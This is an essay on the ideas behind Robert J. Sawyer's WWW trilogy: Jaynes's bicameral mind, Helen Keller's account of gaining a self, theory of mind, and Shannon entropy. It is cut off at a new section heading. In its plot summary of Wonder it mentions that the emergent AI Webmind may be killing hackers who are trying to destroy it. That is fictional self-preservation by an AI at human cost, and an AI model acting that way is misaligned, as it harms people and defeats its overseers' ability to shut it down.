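# Robert J. Sawyer on how minds come to be: Julian Jaynes, Helen Keller and theory of mind in his fiction

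## Which ideas about the mind does Sawyer draw on?

Robert J. Sawyer (born 1960) is a Canadian science-fiction writer who has written about twenty-five novels and won both the Hugo and Nebula awards. Many of his novels are about minds. In *The Terminal Experiment* (1995), a biomedical engineer finds scientific proof of the soul, and in *Mindscan* (2005), people upload their consciousness. The WWW trilogy (*Wake*, 2009; *Watch*, 2010; *Wonder*, 2011) is about Webmind, a conscious entity that arises in the infrastructure of the World Wide Web. For the trilogy, Sawyer drew on Julian Jaynes's theory of how ancient people thought, Helen Keller's memories of life before language, and research into how one mind understands another.

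Sawyer began studying psychology as a college minor in 1979. Behaviourism, the school of B. F. Skinner that confined psychology to what goes into an organism and what comes out, was still influential, and in Locus' *Robert J. Sawyer* he recalled that the word "consciousness" never came up in his courses. This puzzled him, since as a fiction writer he was trying to put streams of consciousness on paper. In the 2010 interview *Robert J. Sawyer*, he told DiChario that the philosophy "absolutely" comes first in his novels. He works out his theme and arguments, then discovers the characters and plot twists as he writes. He described the same habit in Middletown Public Library's *Interview with Robert J. Sawyer* (2020).

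Sawyer (2009) acknowledges his influences in *Wake Acknowledgments*, where he thanks a philosopher who wrote about Keller and mentions that he belongs to the Julian Jaynes Society.

### Jaynes and the bicameral mind

Julian Jaynes (1920–1997) was a Princeton psychologist who spent his early career studying learning in animals, from protozoa to cats, hoping to trace the evolution of consciousness. He came to think that animal learning was the wrong place to look for it. In *The Origin of Consciousness in the Breakdown of the Bicameral Mind* (1976), he argued that people learned to be conscious about three thousand years ago, and that before then they obeyed voices they took for gods.

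This sounds less wild given how narrowly Jaynes defines consciousness. In *Consciousness and the Voices of the Mind*, a 1983 lecture, he lists things that can happen without it. One is perception, since otherwise we would have to call white blood cells conscious for sensing and devouring bacteria. Another is learning, since the leg of a beheaded cockroach can acquire conditioned responses. Judgement is a third. In 1901 Karl Marbe, a graduate student at Würzburg, asked his professors, all practised introspectors, to say which of two weights was heavier. They were conscious of the problem and the materials, but found no conscious content in the judgement itself. Jaynes thought we overrate consciousness for the same reason that someone searching a dark room with a flashlight would find light wherever they pointed it. He concluded that there could once have been people who spoke, learned and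 solved problems with no consciousness at all.

This leaves introspection, which Jaynes derives from metaphor. Suppose an early speaker solves a problem, has no word for what has just happened, and says that he "sees" the answer. "See" is the metaphier, the familiar term, and the mental event it describes is the metaphrand. Seeing has associations (paraphiers), above all with space, because whatever one sees is somewhere. These carry over to the mental event and become new features of it (paraphrands). After enough repetition, speakers have a "mind-space" in which they can approach a problem or view it from another side. The body's counterpart, the analog "I", moves about in mind-space as the body does in a room. A third feature, narratization, constantly fits events into a story with a before and an after. Jaynes's rule is that "no operation goes on in consciousness that was not in behavior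 first."

Consciousness therefore cannot be older than language, which Jaynes put at 50,000 years at most, and historians have a better chance than biologists of finding the origin of consciousness. He studied the *Iliad* because it is the earliest Greek text long enough to search for evidence of it. In the parts he took to be oldest, nobody introspects, reminisces or deliberates. When a hero faces a choice, a god tells him what to do and he obeys. After robbing Achilles of his mistress, Agamemnon blames Zeus and fate rather than himself.

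Jaynes took such passages literally, as reports of auditory hallucinations. The bicameral mind, which he named after a legislature with two chambers, had one part that made decisions and another that followed them, and neither was conscious. People got through an ordinary day by habit, but the stress of a new decision set off a voice, and the hearer obeyed because he had no mind-space in which to question it. Jaynes thought this mentality was useful in farming towns, which from about 9000 BC grew too large for a chief to be present everywhere, because people who hallucinated his orders could follow them in his absence.

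In Jaynes's account, such a society ran smoothly until overpopulation, catastrophes such as the eruption of Thera, and the migrations that followed disrupted it. He also blamed writing, because people can turn away from a tablet but not from a voice. He dated the breakdown, and with it the start of consciousness, to between 1400 and 600 BC. In a Mesopotamian poem from that time, the speaker laments a god who has forsaken him and disappeared. Divination spread, perhaps because people who had lost their orders wanted new ones. By about 600 BC the Athenian lawgiver Solon was talking about the mind much as we do. Jaynes saw a remnant of the old mentality in the voices that people with schizophrenia hear, and he cited a 1983 survey suggesting that about half of the general population hears a voice at some time.

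Jaynes's neurological model is the best-known part of his theory. In it, the right hemisphere of the brain stored commands and sent them, in the compact code of language, to the left hemisphere, which spoke and acted. Jaynes called the model the simplest idea worth trying to disprove and "not at all a necessary part" of what he was claiming.

Jaynes dismissed two rival explanations of consciousness. One was emergence, the appearance in a complex system of a property that none of its parts has, which he called a label that "bandages our ignorance". The other was the view that consciousness originates in matter itself, an idea newly popular with some physicists because of quantum mechanics. Sawyer admires Jaynes, but he also likes emergence and quantum theories of mind.

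### The case against Jaynes

Richard Dawkins, as Robinson reports in *How Old is the Self?*, thought Jaynes's book "either complete rubbish or a work of consummate genius". Academics have mostly leaned towards the first view. An early critic, the philosopher Ned Block (1977), took Jaynes's "consciousness" to mean the ability to think, plan, want and deceive. He replied in *Was Man Really Unconscious for Centuries?* that chimpanzees can do all of that. One joined two short sticks to reach a banana, and others have filled their mouths with water and coaxed a disliked keeper within spitting range. Ancient literature is full of schemes too. Joseph's brothers dip his coat in goat's blood to fool their father, and Patroclus puts on a disguise to frighten the Trojans. Block wrote that even if a voice told Odysseus to build the wooden horse, Odysseus still planned the trick, because the voice was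 his own. His simpler explanation of the texts was that the ancients thought as we do but had a false theory about where their thoughts came from.

Block later put this more sharply, accusing Jaynes of confusing consciousness with the concept of it. He argued that consciousness existed before the Greeks had words for it, just as gravity existed before Newton thought of it. The best reply comes from Sleutels (2006), in *Greek Zombies*, whose title plays on the philosophical zombie, an imagined being that behaves like a conscious person but has no inner experience. Sleutels points out that Block hardly argues for the comparison with gravity and just calls the alternative ridiculous. The comparison needs an argument because some things, such as chess, can't exist until people have a concept of them. Jaynes thought consciousness was one of these things, and gave it the same order of reality as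 mathematics.

Block also distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, which a creature has if there is something it is like to be that creature, from access consciousness, which is the ability to use what one perceives in reasoning, action and speech. He thinks both are obviously part of our biology. He is probably right about phenomenal consciousness, but if Jaynes's theory is about introspection, it can allow that Achilles felt his wounds. That thesis is narrower and more believable than the title of his book suggests. The chimpanzee with the sticks is also weak evidence against him, since he had already granted that problem-solving doesn't require consciousness. Deceit is harder for him to explain. Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Jaynes, Julian* notes that lying is hard to fit into a bicameral mind, which is why Jaynes emphasized the wily Odysseus of the later *Odyssey*. But there is already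 deceit in the *Iliad*, where Patroclus disguises himself as Achilles.

The historical evidence also has problems. *Julian Jaynes*, a short dismissal from 1997, says that Jaynes seems not to know how epic poetry is composed. That is unfair to the lecture, in which he describes the *Iliad* as the oral work of a long succession of bards, with later additions. However, his treatment of the additions is a problem. He concedes that Nestor's long speech in Book XI and Achilles' reply to Odysseus in Book IX do not fit, and counts them as exceptions. Unless scholars can date those passages on other grounds, he risks discarding them because they contradict him. Kuijsten's *Critiques & Responses Part 1*, a list kept for the Julian Jaynes Society, records further disputes, including McCarthy-Jones's objection that Jaynes misdescribed a carving of a Mesopotamian king before an empty throne.

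According to the Encyclopedia, any neurological basis for the theory soon proved fatally flawed. Defenders disagree. The Julian Jaynes Society's *Julian Jaynes's Theory* quotes Andrea Cavanna and Andrea Nani, who wrote in 2014 that brain imaging had traced the voices of schizophrenic patients to the right temporal lobe, as Jaynes would expect. Kuijsten also lists Cavanna among the theory's critics, for objecting that evolution had too little time to rewire the brain. That objection is easy to answer, because Jaynes thought people learned consciousness, and learning needs no new anatomy. But the imaging is weak support for the theory, because it concerns patients alive today, and a right-sided source for their voices would not show that everyone in Bronze Age Greece heard voices.

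Jaynes considered a weaker version of his theory, in which consciousness arose soon after language and coexisted with the voices until they faded. This version would answer most objections about dates, including the view that consciousness is at least 35,000 years old, which the Society's *Summary of Evidence for the Bicameral Mind Theory* lists as an alternative. Jaynes rejected it because almost nothing could refute it.

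### Keller's soul dawn

Jaynes had only texts and statues as evidence, but Helen Keller (1880–1968) could describe from her own experience how a mind comes to be. An illness in her second year left her deaf and blind, and she had almost no language until Anne Sullivan came to teach her in March 1887, shortly before her seventh birthday.

In *The Story of My Life* (1903), Keller describes the famous scene at the water pump. For weeks Sullivan had spelled words into her palm, and Keller had copied the finger movements without knowing that words existed. Then Sullivan held one of Keller's hands under the spout and spelled "water" into the other. Keller grasped that the movements meant the water running over her hand, and that everything had a name. She had smashed a doll earlier that day without regret, but after the pump she went back to the pieces, tried to put them together and cried.

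Keller returned to the subject in *The World I Live In* (1908), in a chapter called "Before the Soul Dawn". The soul dawn is the beginning of her conscious life, and she calls the time before it a "no-world". She says she felt anger, satisfaction and desire then, but had neither will nor intellect. When she wanted ice cream, she tasted it on her tongue and felt the freezer turning in her hand. She made a sign, and her mother understood. When she smelled rain, she ran to shut the window. She attributes all this to the kind of association that makes animals take shelter.

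Keller does not mention the pump in this version. She says that when the lessons began she noticed no change in herself, only an easier way of getting what she wanted, "the turning of the freezer on a larger scale". By her account, she became conscious when she learned the meaning of "I" and "me" and found that she was something. This does not quite contradict the other book, but there the decisive word was "water" rather than a pronoun. Her emphasis on "I" is close to Jaynes's theory, in which the analog "I" also comes from language.

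In "Helen Keller as Cognitive Scientist" (1996), the philosopher Justin Leiber takes Keller seriously as evidence. Sawyer (2013), in *Helen Keller paper*, names Leiber's paper as one of the inspirations for the trilogy. Philosophers had long hoped to learn about language from children who grew up without it, such as the wild boy of Aveyron, but those cases are hard to interpret. Leiber argues that Keller's case is unique because others carefully recorded each stage of her development and she could later describe it thoughtfully herself. He thinks cognitive scientists neglected this anecdotal but rich material because William Gibson's play *The Miracle Worker* had turned her into a myth.

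Keller's account may be unreliable because she described a mind without language twenty years later, in language, after a degree at Radcliffe College. She quotes Byron's lines on a prisoner in a dungeon to convey the emptiness. She says that she remembers the time through touch, yet elsewhere in the same book she admits that she can only know what those years were like from the testimony of family and friends. Jaynes's view of memory adds to the doubt. He observed that people who recall a swim tend to see themselves from above, as they never did in the water, so memory rebuilds the past as it must have been. An adult with a rich inner life who tries to remember lacking one may just be imagining their present mind with parts removed.

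Keller also already had some language. She had begun to talk before her illness, and kept a sound for "water" after losing her other words. An essay in Nautilus draws on her memoir to argue that her intellect was active long before the pump. Her sign for ice cream also suggests this, since a child who makes a sign to her mother expects her mother to understand it. Keller's case is good evidence that language changed her mind enormously and fast, but much weaker evidence that she had no conscious self before.

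### Theory of mind

What that child knew about her mother is a question about "theory of mind", a term Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced in a paper on chimpanzees. An individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states, such as wanting, knowing or believing, to itself and to others. They called it a theory because no one can observe such states directly and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour.

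Their subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. They showed her thirty-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas that were, for instance, too high up or behind a box full of cement blocks. The trainer froze the tape on its last five seconds, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving her hints. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes came on the problem with the cement blocks, which a strong animal might not see a need to remove.

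Premack and Woodruff thought Sarah understood what the man wanted and assumed he knew how to get it. They admitted that the experiment could not settle this, because she might have been completing a familiar sequence or choosing what she would do in his place. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter needs a case in which the other individual is wrong and the subject knows it.

Sawyer draws on the false-belief test, which psychologists developed for children in the 1980s. In the best-known version, a child watches a doll called Sally put a marble in her basket and leave. While she is away, another doll, Anne, moves it to a box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child where she will look for it. To answer correctly that she will look in the basket, the child must distinguish Sally's belief from the facts. Most three-year-olds wrongly say the box, but most five-year-olds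 answer correctly. Chimpanzees did well in later experiments on what others want, see and know, but for decades showed no sign of grasping a false belief. In 2016, an eye-tracking study found that apes looked towards the place where a mistaken person was about to search.

Beliefs can also be about other beliefs. Suppose Sally watched through the keyhole as Anne moved the marble. Both now know where it is, but Anne still thinks that Sally thinks it is in the basket, and will be surprised when Sally goes to the box. If Anne had seen her at the keyhole, Anne would know that Sally knows, and would not be surprised. Each layer of belief changes what a clever player should do next. Premack and Woodruff give the example "Mary knows that John thinks he will win" and think that people grow uncomfortable after about four layers.

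### Language, a divided brain or another mind

Jaynes and Keller agree that there is no self without language. Jaynes's history also requires an earlier mind in two parts, whose voices, heard as gods, had to fall silent. But he never made two hemispheres a condition of consciousness, and the metaphors that build his analog "I" could in principle do so in a brain that had never heard such voices.

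Keller learned language through another person's hand, and other people matter more in her account than the scene at the pump suggests. She writes that after the soul dawn, she had to learn the outward signs of fear, pain and happiness in others and compare them with her own feelings before she found her identity. In her account, she had a sense of "I" before she understood other minds, and understanding them completed it.

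Premack and Woodruff define attributing mental states to oneself and to others as one ability, without specifying which comes first. A creature might therefore learn to understand other minds before its own. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander has since reinterpreted Jaynes along these lines. It is hard to tell from Sarah's case whether the ability requires language, because her trainers had taught her a simple visual language years before she saw the tapes.

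## How does the Web become conscious in Wake?

*Wake* follows Caitlin Decter, a fifteen-year-old math prodigy, blind from birth, whose family has just moved from Texas to Waterloo, Ontario. An operation meant to give her sight also lets her see the structure of the World Wide Web, where she finds a mind that nobody built. *Novel Synopsis* (Sawyer, 2009) retells the plot stage by stage as a refresher for readers about to start the sequel.

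### From stray packets to Webmind

Data crosses the internet in packets. Each packet carries a counter that every machine on its route lowers by one, and when the counter reaches zero the next machine discards the packet, so lost packets don't circulate forever. According to Logos Con Carne's *Sawyer* (2022), faulty software in the novel has corrupted some of these counters, and billions of packets that never expire have built up over the years. Each time one passes through a node, its checksum (a number used to catch errors) flips between odd and even, like a bit switching between 1 and 0.

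Caitlin and the scientists around her come to think that the packets form cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update together by one rule, based only on each cell's state and those of its neighbours. In the best-known example, John Conway's Game of Life (1970), a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. These rules can produce shapes that move across the grid, and even a working computer, so if a computer could have a mind, an automaton could too. It is harder to believe that stray packets could form an automaton. Flipping gives each packet two states, but an automaton also needs a rule that ties each cell to its neighbours, and packets travelling through the internet have no obvious neighbours.

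The mind in the packets begins with no sense of time or of anything outside itself. Then a deadly bird flu breaks out in China's Shanxi province. The government kills 10,000 peasants to contain it and, to hide what it has done, puts up a firewall that cuts the country's telephone and internet links with the outside world. The firewall splits the mind in two. Hackers, among them a dissident blogger called Sinanthropus, make holes in it that let the two parts interact. The entity recognizes something other than itself, and from this it realizes that it exists. It also becomes aware of past, present and future, learns to count to three and begins to think abstractly. When Beijing restores the links, the parts merge into a single mind that is much smarter and fully self-aware.

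The Web entity gets its first view of our world through Caitlin, who is blind because her retinas garble the signals they send to her brain. Masayuki Kuroda, an information theorist in Tokyo, gives her an implant that passes the signals to a pocket computer, the "eyePod", for correction. The eyePod can also receive data from the Web, and when it does, Caitlin sees the Web's structure as lights and lines. Kuroda theorizes that her visual cortex, unused for sight, had taken over navigating online. The entity links to huge numbers of points, comes across the eyePod, and sees itself as Caitlin sees it. Once a software patch gives her ordinary vision, it watches our world through her eye and works out that objects fall and that other living beings exist. When she looks in a mirror, it sees her face for the first time and tries to send her the picture.

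Caitlin has never seen printed letters, so she practises on a children's literacy website. The entity assumes the lessons are for it. Kuroda then finds her lessons echoed in her data feed as the text APPLEBALLCATDOGEGGFROG. Caitlin resolves to do for the entity what Anne Sullivan did for Keller. She uses an image of the Web to teach it about websites, links and the transfer of information, and it has something like Keller's moment at the water pump. Next she leads it to Cyc, a database of common-sense facts such as "birds can usually fly", then to a dictionary, Wikipedia and Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Kara.Reviews' *Review of WWW* quotes a passage in which the entity absorbs more than 25,000 books in eight hours, which it calls "an eternity".

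On Caitlin's sixteenth birthday, the entity contacts her by instant messenger. It has found no mention anywhere of a consciousness on the Web, so it asks her, "Who am I?" She shows it a picture of the Earth from space, plays it the Apollo 8 crew's reaction to that sight, and tells the entity that it and humanity make up one small, fragile world. The entity names itself Webmind, a term Sawyer borrowed, with permission, from the artificial-intelligence researcher Ben Goertzel.

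| Stage in *Wake* | Closest source |
|---|---|
| Bare awareness, without past or future | Keller's "no-world" |
| The firewall cuts the mind in two | Jaynes's bicameral mind |
| One part discovers the other | Theory of mind |
| The parts reunite | Jaynes, as Sawyer reads him |
| Sight through the implant | Mirror tests of self-recognition in animals |
| Words repeated without understanding | Keller copying Sullivan's finger movements |
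| The image of websites and links | The water pump |
| Cyc, Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg | Artificial-intelligence research |
| "Who am I?" | Keller learning the meaning of "I" |

### The firewall and the bicameral mind

In a 2009 note on page 69 of the novel, Sawyer writes that consciousness emerges when the two parts of the Web reunite, "not unlike what Jaynes says happened" when the hemispheres of the brain began to communicate effectively. Jaynes's neurological model is nearly the opposite, because in it the gods' voices were already communication between the hemispheres, and consciousness came when that communication broke down.

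Page 69 itself is closer to Jaynes. It mentions the catastrophes and mass migrations he blamed for the breakdown, and says people then realized the voices were their own, although in Jaynes the voices mostly fall silent. The passage then calls this a "soul dawn" for the whole human race, joining Jaynes's theory to Keller's phrase.

The two parts of Webmind also behave differently from Jaynes's two chambers, because neither gives orders or obeys them. The important point is that each can perceive the other. Matthews (2014), in *Through a glass, brightly*, quotes Webmind's memory of the reunion: "I had seen myself as the other saw me." A bicameral hero takes the voice for a god and never sees himself from the god's side. Real divided brains also give Sawyer's account little support. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the hemispheres. Experiments on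 these patients can show the halves working separately, yet the patients usually report feeling like the same single person as before. But they already had a sense of self before the operation, whereas the young Webmind has none before the firewall.

Caitlin reads Jaynes's book and reviews it on Amazon under her online name, Calculass. Sawyer reproduces the review in *Sawyer to present keynote at Julian Jaynes conference*. She gives the book five stars but disagrees with it. She believes self-awareness "emerges when you realize that there's someone other than you." She thinks most people reach this point at birth, and names Keller as an exception. She can't think of a way to test Jaynes's theory and guesses that we'll never know if he was right.

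This is a character's opinion, but the plot follows it more closely than it follows Jaynes. Webmind becomes aware of itself by discovering something else, without losing a god's voice or building an inner space out of metaphors. In *Games, Minds, and Sci-Fi*, David Robinson (2014) thinks it is significant that Webmind becomes self-aware through its encounter with another mind. Robinson is an economist whom Sawyer thanks in the book for his suggestions.

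Caitlin's theory is stronger than her example, Helen Keller. Keller was making signs to her mother long before her soul dawn, so she knew that someone else existed, yet by her own account she still had no self. Caitlin also gives up too quickly on testing Jaynes's theory, since a long introspective text securely dated to 2000 BC would count heavily against it.

In *New Science-Fiction Novel Features Julian Jaynes*, Sawyer told fellow members of the Julian Jaynes Society in 2009 that the comparison with Jaynes is "quite explicit in the book". Two months later an anthropologist's review, Neuroanthropology's *WWW* (2009), called Jaynes's book provocative for its time but "not good science today". Sawyer replied that he never suggests Jaynes was right about how human consciousness came into being, though he added that academics still took a serious interest in Jaynes. His two statements are compatible,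 since a writer can compare his plot to a theory without believing it. In 2010 he gave the keynote address at the Julian Jaynes Conference on Consciousness at the University of Prince Edward Island.

### A self before language

Sawyer pitched the novel to publishers as "William Gibson meets William Gibson". One Gibson wrote the cyberpunk novel *Neuromancer*, and the other wrote *The Miracle Worker*, the play from which Sawyer first learned about Keller and Sullivan. In a 2009 interview with Reactor, then called Tor.com, he said that his template was in many ways a high-tech version of their story. The web consciousness, alone and deprived of sensory input, is his Keller, and Caitlin is his Annie Sullivan. Big Other's *Blogging the Hugos* (2010) calls *Wake* "the story of Helen Keller rewritten as science fiction". The reviewer meant this as a complaint, but it fairly describes Sawyer's plan.

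The lessons fit Keller's story best. The entity sends back its string of apples and balls with as little understanding as Keller had when she first copied Sullivan's finger movements. At the pump, Sullivan matched a word to something Keller could feel on her hand. Caitlin likewise begins with the entity's own surroundings, websites and links. Unlike Sullivan, who could already read, Caitlin is learning her letters alongside her pupil. The novel's epigraph, which appears with the first chapter in K12savings' *WWW*, is a line of Keller's that describes Caitlin and Webmind well: "What a blind person needs is not a teacher but another self."

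Keller says her self began with language, but Webmind has known that it exists since the firewall, long before its first word. If Keller is right that selfhood needs language, Webmind could not have discovered itself through the hackers' holes. If Webmind's history is possible, Keller's self could have existed before the pump, which gave her much knowledge and a way to reach other people. Sawyer uses her story for Webmind's education, which begins when it already has a self.

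An abandoned draft suggests that Sawyer chose this order deliberately. In *WWW*, Sawyer (2010) prints the first words he wrote for the trilogy, on 5 November 2004. They begin with Descartes's "Cogito, ergo sum" ("I think, therefore I am"). The draft's narrator knows no language and nobody else, yet it is certain that it exists because it is aware of its own thoughts. Sawyer kept none of this, and the published book opens with "a vague, ethereal sense of being" and no "I". He moved the discovery of the self from solitary thought to the meeting with another.

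Sawyer still had to put a wordless mind into words. Canadian Literature's *Posthuman in Waterloo* objects that Webmind is "fully in control of language" from its first awareness, and that it brings up complex concepts only to say that it doesn't understand them. The opening line, "Not darkness, for that implies an understanding of light", does this. Keller had the same difficulty describing her no-world. SFScope's *A reivew of Wake by Robert J. Sawyer* (2009) praises Sawyer for showing the rising consciousness from the inside, when earlier writers had shown such minds only from the outside.

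### Shannon entropy

When Caitlin notices the grid of flickering cells behind the Web, nobody knows whether it means anything. Kuroda and her father, a physicist, start with a Zipf plot, which ranks the units of a signal by how often they occur and plots frequency against rank on logarithmic scales. In a human language, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on, which gives a line with a slope of −1. The plot of the cells has the same slope, and the scientists conclude that the cells contain information. This is weak evidence, because a monkey hitting typewriter keys at random, including the space bar, would produce nearly the same line, as the psychologist George Miller pointed out in 1957.

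They then turn to Shannon entropy, named after Claude Shannon, who worked out the mathematics at Bell Laboratories in the 1940s to measure the information going through telephone lines. The Shannon entropy of order n measures how unpredictable the next symbol in a message is once the preceding n−1 symbols are known:

Hₙ = −Σ p(b, s) log₂ p(s | b)

Here b is a block of n−1 symbols and s is the symbol after it. The term p(b, s) is the probability of finding b followed by s, and p(s | b) is the probability that s comes next, given b. The sum runs over every combination of b and s, and the result is in bits. At order 1 there is no preceding block, so the formula becomes H₁ = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s).

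In the endless string AABBAABB..., the two letters are equally common, so H₁ = −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing one preceding letter doesn't help, because each letter is followed equally often by A and B, so H₂ is also 1 bit. But AA and AB are always followed by B, and BB and BA by A, so knowing two preceding letters determines the next one and H₃ = 0. With coin tosses, the entropy would stay at 1 bit however far back one looked. A drop in entropy therefore shows that the string has structure, and the order at which the drops stop shows how far back that structure reaches.

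Biologists and astronomers have used the same mathematics on animals. Hanser, Doyle and colleagues (2004) discuss its possible use in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence in *Information Theory Applied to Animal Communication Systems*. The SETI Institute's *Animal Communication Information Theory and SETI* lists bottlenose dolphins, humpback whales and squirrel monkeys among the species studied. Researchers from the institute explain in *Nautilus* that the method can gauge how much rule structure a message has without anyone knowing what it means, which makes it suitable for Caitlin's problem.

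The first plot by Caitlin's father shows only second-order entropy. Her later plots show third-order and then fourth-order entropy. After the Web reads Project Gutenberg, the score is 16.4, which she takes to be double the human level, since the usual figure for English is eight or nine. The decimal is odd because an order counts symbols and should be a whole number. Measuring such a high order is also harder than the novel suggests. With 26 letters and a space, there are 7.6 trillion possible blocks of nine characters and about 80 billion trillion of sixteen, so even a library of 25,000 books would be far too small a sample.

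A larger problem is that the score measures the signal, not whatever produced it. A printed *Hamlet* has the same entropy as the text in an actor's head. A very simple machine can also score high, such as the shift register, a small circuit engineers use to make pseudo-random noise. With sixteen bits and suitable wiring, it produces ones and zeros that look like coin tosses up to the sixteenth order and become perfectly predictable at the seventeenth. The structure in its output spans longer sequences than the structure in Webmind's, yet the circuit has no experiences. The rising scores are good evidence that something on the Web is changing in response to the lessons, but Caitlin can't determine from them whether it feels anything.

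### Sawyer's doubts about complexity

In March 2009, Sawyer quoted a remark by Tim Berners-Lee, the Web's inventor, that there were 100 billion web pages, roughly as many as there are neurons in a human brain. Sawyer called this pretty much his starting point for *Wake*. He told Reactor that he had accepted the received wisdom that consciousness inevitably emerges in sufficiently complex systems, but grew more sceptical as he read and thought about it. He kept throwing out large sections of the manuscript because he didn't believe them.

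The book took him four years. He had sold it as a single novel called *Webmind*, but after most of a year he decided the idea was too big for one book and gave the publisher a different novel, *Rollback*, instead. In August 2006 he held a brainstorming session at Google's headquarters, which cofounder Larry Page attended. He credits computer scientists and cognitive theorists with helping him reach a scenario he could accept.

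In that scenario, complexity is not enough to make Webmind self-aware, since it also needs the split and the contact between its parts. But in Sawyer's own synopsis, a consciousness had begun to emerge before the firewall went up, and awareness is already present on the first page of the novel. Sawyer uses the split and contact to explain self-awareness but still relies on complexity to explain awareness itself, which is harder to explain because it is what Block calls phenomenal consciousness.

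Readers disagreed about how much the firewall contributes to the Web's consciousness. One commenter on the Big Other review argued that the bird flu caused the firewall and the firewall caused the mind, while the reviewer had never been sure that the timing was more than coincidence. The synopsis partly supports the commenter, because the split in the Web speeds up the development of a mind that had already started to form.

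In *Wake by Robert J. Sawyer* (2010), the blogger at Auxiliary Memory loved the novel but doubted that consciousness would arise from complexity at all. Cellular automata create patterns, he wrote, "but do they recognize them?" Drawing on Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence*, he argued that a mind grows out of pattern recognition, and self-awareness out of a mind with language. The internet might make a good nervous system, but someone would first have to build a pattern recognizer as good as the human neocortex. An automaton as rich as the Game of Life could run such a recognizer, since it can run any program, but something would have to arrange its cells. Natural selection shaped brains over hundreds of millions of years, and nothing comparable has shaped the stray packets. The blogger expected that a scientist would one day raise an artificial mind by teaching it to see and hear while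 it learned a language. Webmind is educated in much the same way, but it is already conscious when its lessons begin.

The Neuroanthropology reviewer objected to the suddenness. He quoted a 2002 speech in which Sawyer said that intelligence and consciousness appeared abruptly 40,000 years ago, in human brains that had already existed for 60,000 years. The reviewer answered that beads, a sign of symbolic thought, go back more than 100,000 years, that a range of animals pass mirror tests of self-awareness, and that new abilities grow out of earlier ones. Sawyer protested that the speech concerned another novel, and that some of these discoveries were more recent and still under debate. His objection about the speech was fair, but the review also quotes his description of *Wake*, where he again says that consciousness "spontaneously emerged" some 40,000 years ago, which is also far earlier than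 Jaynes's date. The reviewer thought the story contradicted this theory, since Webmind wakes through its dealings with Caitlin and the knowledge people have put online.

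## What does knowing about other minds add in Watch and Wonder?

*Wake* is about where consciousness comes from. In its sequels, *Watch* and *Wonder*, consciousness is useful because it lets a being work out what others want and choose to help them, even if evolution has inclined it to compete.

*Watch* begins moments after *Wake* ends. Caitlin tells her parents about Webmind, her father Malcolm tests the claim, and Kuroda writes software that lets Webmind view pictures online. Caitlin decides to call Webmind "he" because "it" makes him sound like a monster. Meanwhile WATCH, a fictional division of the US National Security Agency, notices the traffic. Colonel Peyton Hume, an Air Force expert on artificial intelligence, wants to follow a secret protocol called Pandora, which recommends destroying any emergent intelligence that the government can't immediately isolate. The attempts to kill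 Webmind fail. According to Logos Con Carne, he announces himself to all of humanity and gets rid of spam to show his good intentions.

In *Wonder*, Hume turns to hackers to bring Webmind down, but the hackers start to vanish. The OverDrive synopsis raises the possibility that Webmind is killing them. Kuroda helps the blogger Sinanthropus, now paraplegic, walk again, unaware that he has a role in China's plans to eliminate Webmind. One critic quoted in *Review Excerpts*, a page of press notices on Sawyer's website, singles out the scene in which Webmind addresses the United Nations. In the epilogue, billions of years later, people have left for the stars and Webmind, who can't leave the internet, is the last mind on Earth.

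### Malcolm's four tests

Caitlin's mother, Barb, fears that a con artist has fooled her daughter. Sawyer (2010), in *Watch*, has Malcolm settle the question with four messages.

In the first test, Malcolm sends Webmind a message ordering it to name the president within four seconds or lose contact forever. He has shuffled the letters inside twenty of the words but kept the first and last in place, so that "respond" becomes "rsepnod". Webmind can't read it and begs his pardon. Malcolm explains that most people take in whole words and can read such text easily, which is roughly true, although Keith Rayner and colleagues found in 2006 that the shuffling slows readers by about a tenth. But Caitlin can't read the message either, because she has only just learned printed letters and reads them one at a time. The test therefore separates practised readers from beginners, whether human or machine.

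Malcolm then asks how many non-English words the message contained. Webmind instantly and correctly answers "Twenty", and Malcolm says most people would spot only half. This is Malcolm's best evidence that no human is typing. The fourth message replaces words with others that sound similar: "With your aid we need" becomes "Wit you're aide Wii knead", and a serial killer becomes a "cereal Keller". People can decode it by hearing the words in their heads, but Webmind has never heard speech and begs pardon again. His failures help convince Malcolm, because a human impostor would have passed.

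The third message is a puzzle about who knew what, and a shorter example works the same way. Suppose Ann knew that Ben knew that the shop was shut. Then Ben did know it was shut, because nobody can know something false. Ann knew it too, if she can draw the same inference. But the premise doesn't settle whether Ben knew that Ann knew, so neither "yes" nor "no" is justified. In general, a "yes" is safe if the people in the question appear in the same order in the premise, even with other people between them.

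Malcolm's premise has eight layers: I, she, you, they, you, I, we, I. He asks about three other chains:

- she, you, I, you, I, you
- you, I, they, she
- I, she, you, we, you

Webmind replies "Yes. No. Yes." Barb asks whether that is right, and Malcolm says, "At least, I think so." He is right to hedge, because none of the chains appears in order in the premise. The answers depend on what "we" means. If it means that you and I each knew, the third answer follows, because "we" supplies the missing "you". The first follows only if "we" means that the matter was common knowledge between us: each of us knew it, knew that the other knew it, and so on without end. The second doesn't follow on either reading, because the premise doesn't settle whether they knew what she knew. Webmind should have said that he couldn't tell.

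Even a perfect score on Malcolm's puzzle would show little theory of mind. He presents it as a check on Webmind's high Shannon entropy and says that no human could parse it without a diagram. Besides parsing, the solver needs only the rule that whatever someone knows is true, and a short program could apply that rule by comparing strings of letters, without understanding what knowing is. The word "knew" also removes the hard part of understanding other minds, which is that beliefs can be false. If Ann only thought that Ben thought the shop was shut, we couldn't conclude anything about what Ben thought or whether the shop was shut. The Sally and Anne test is useful to psychologists because Sally has a false belief, which nobody in Malcolm's puzzle has.

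### What Caitlin would want

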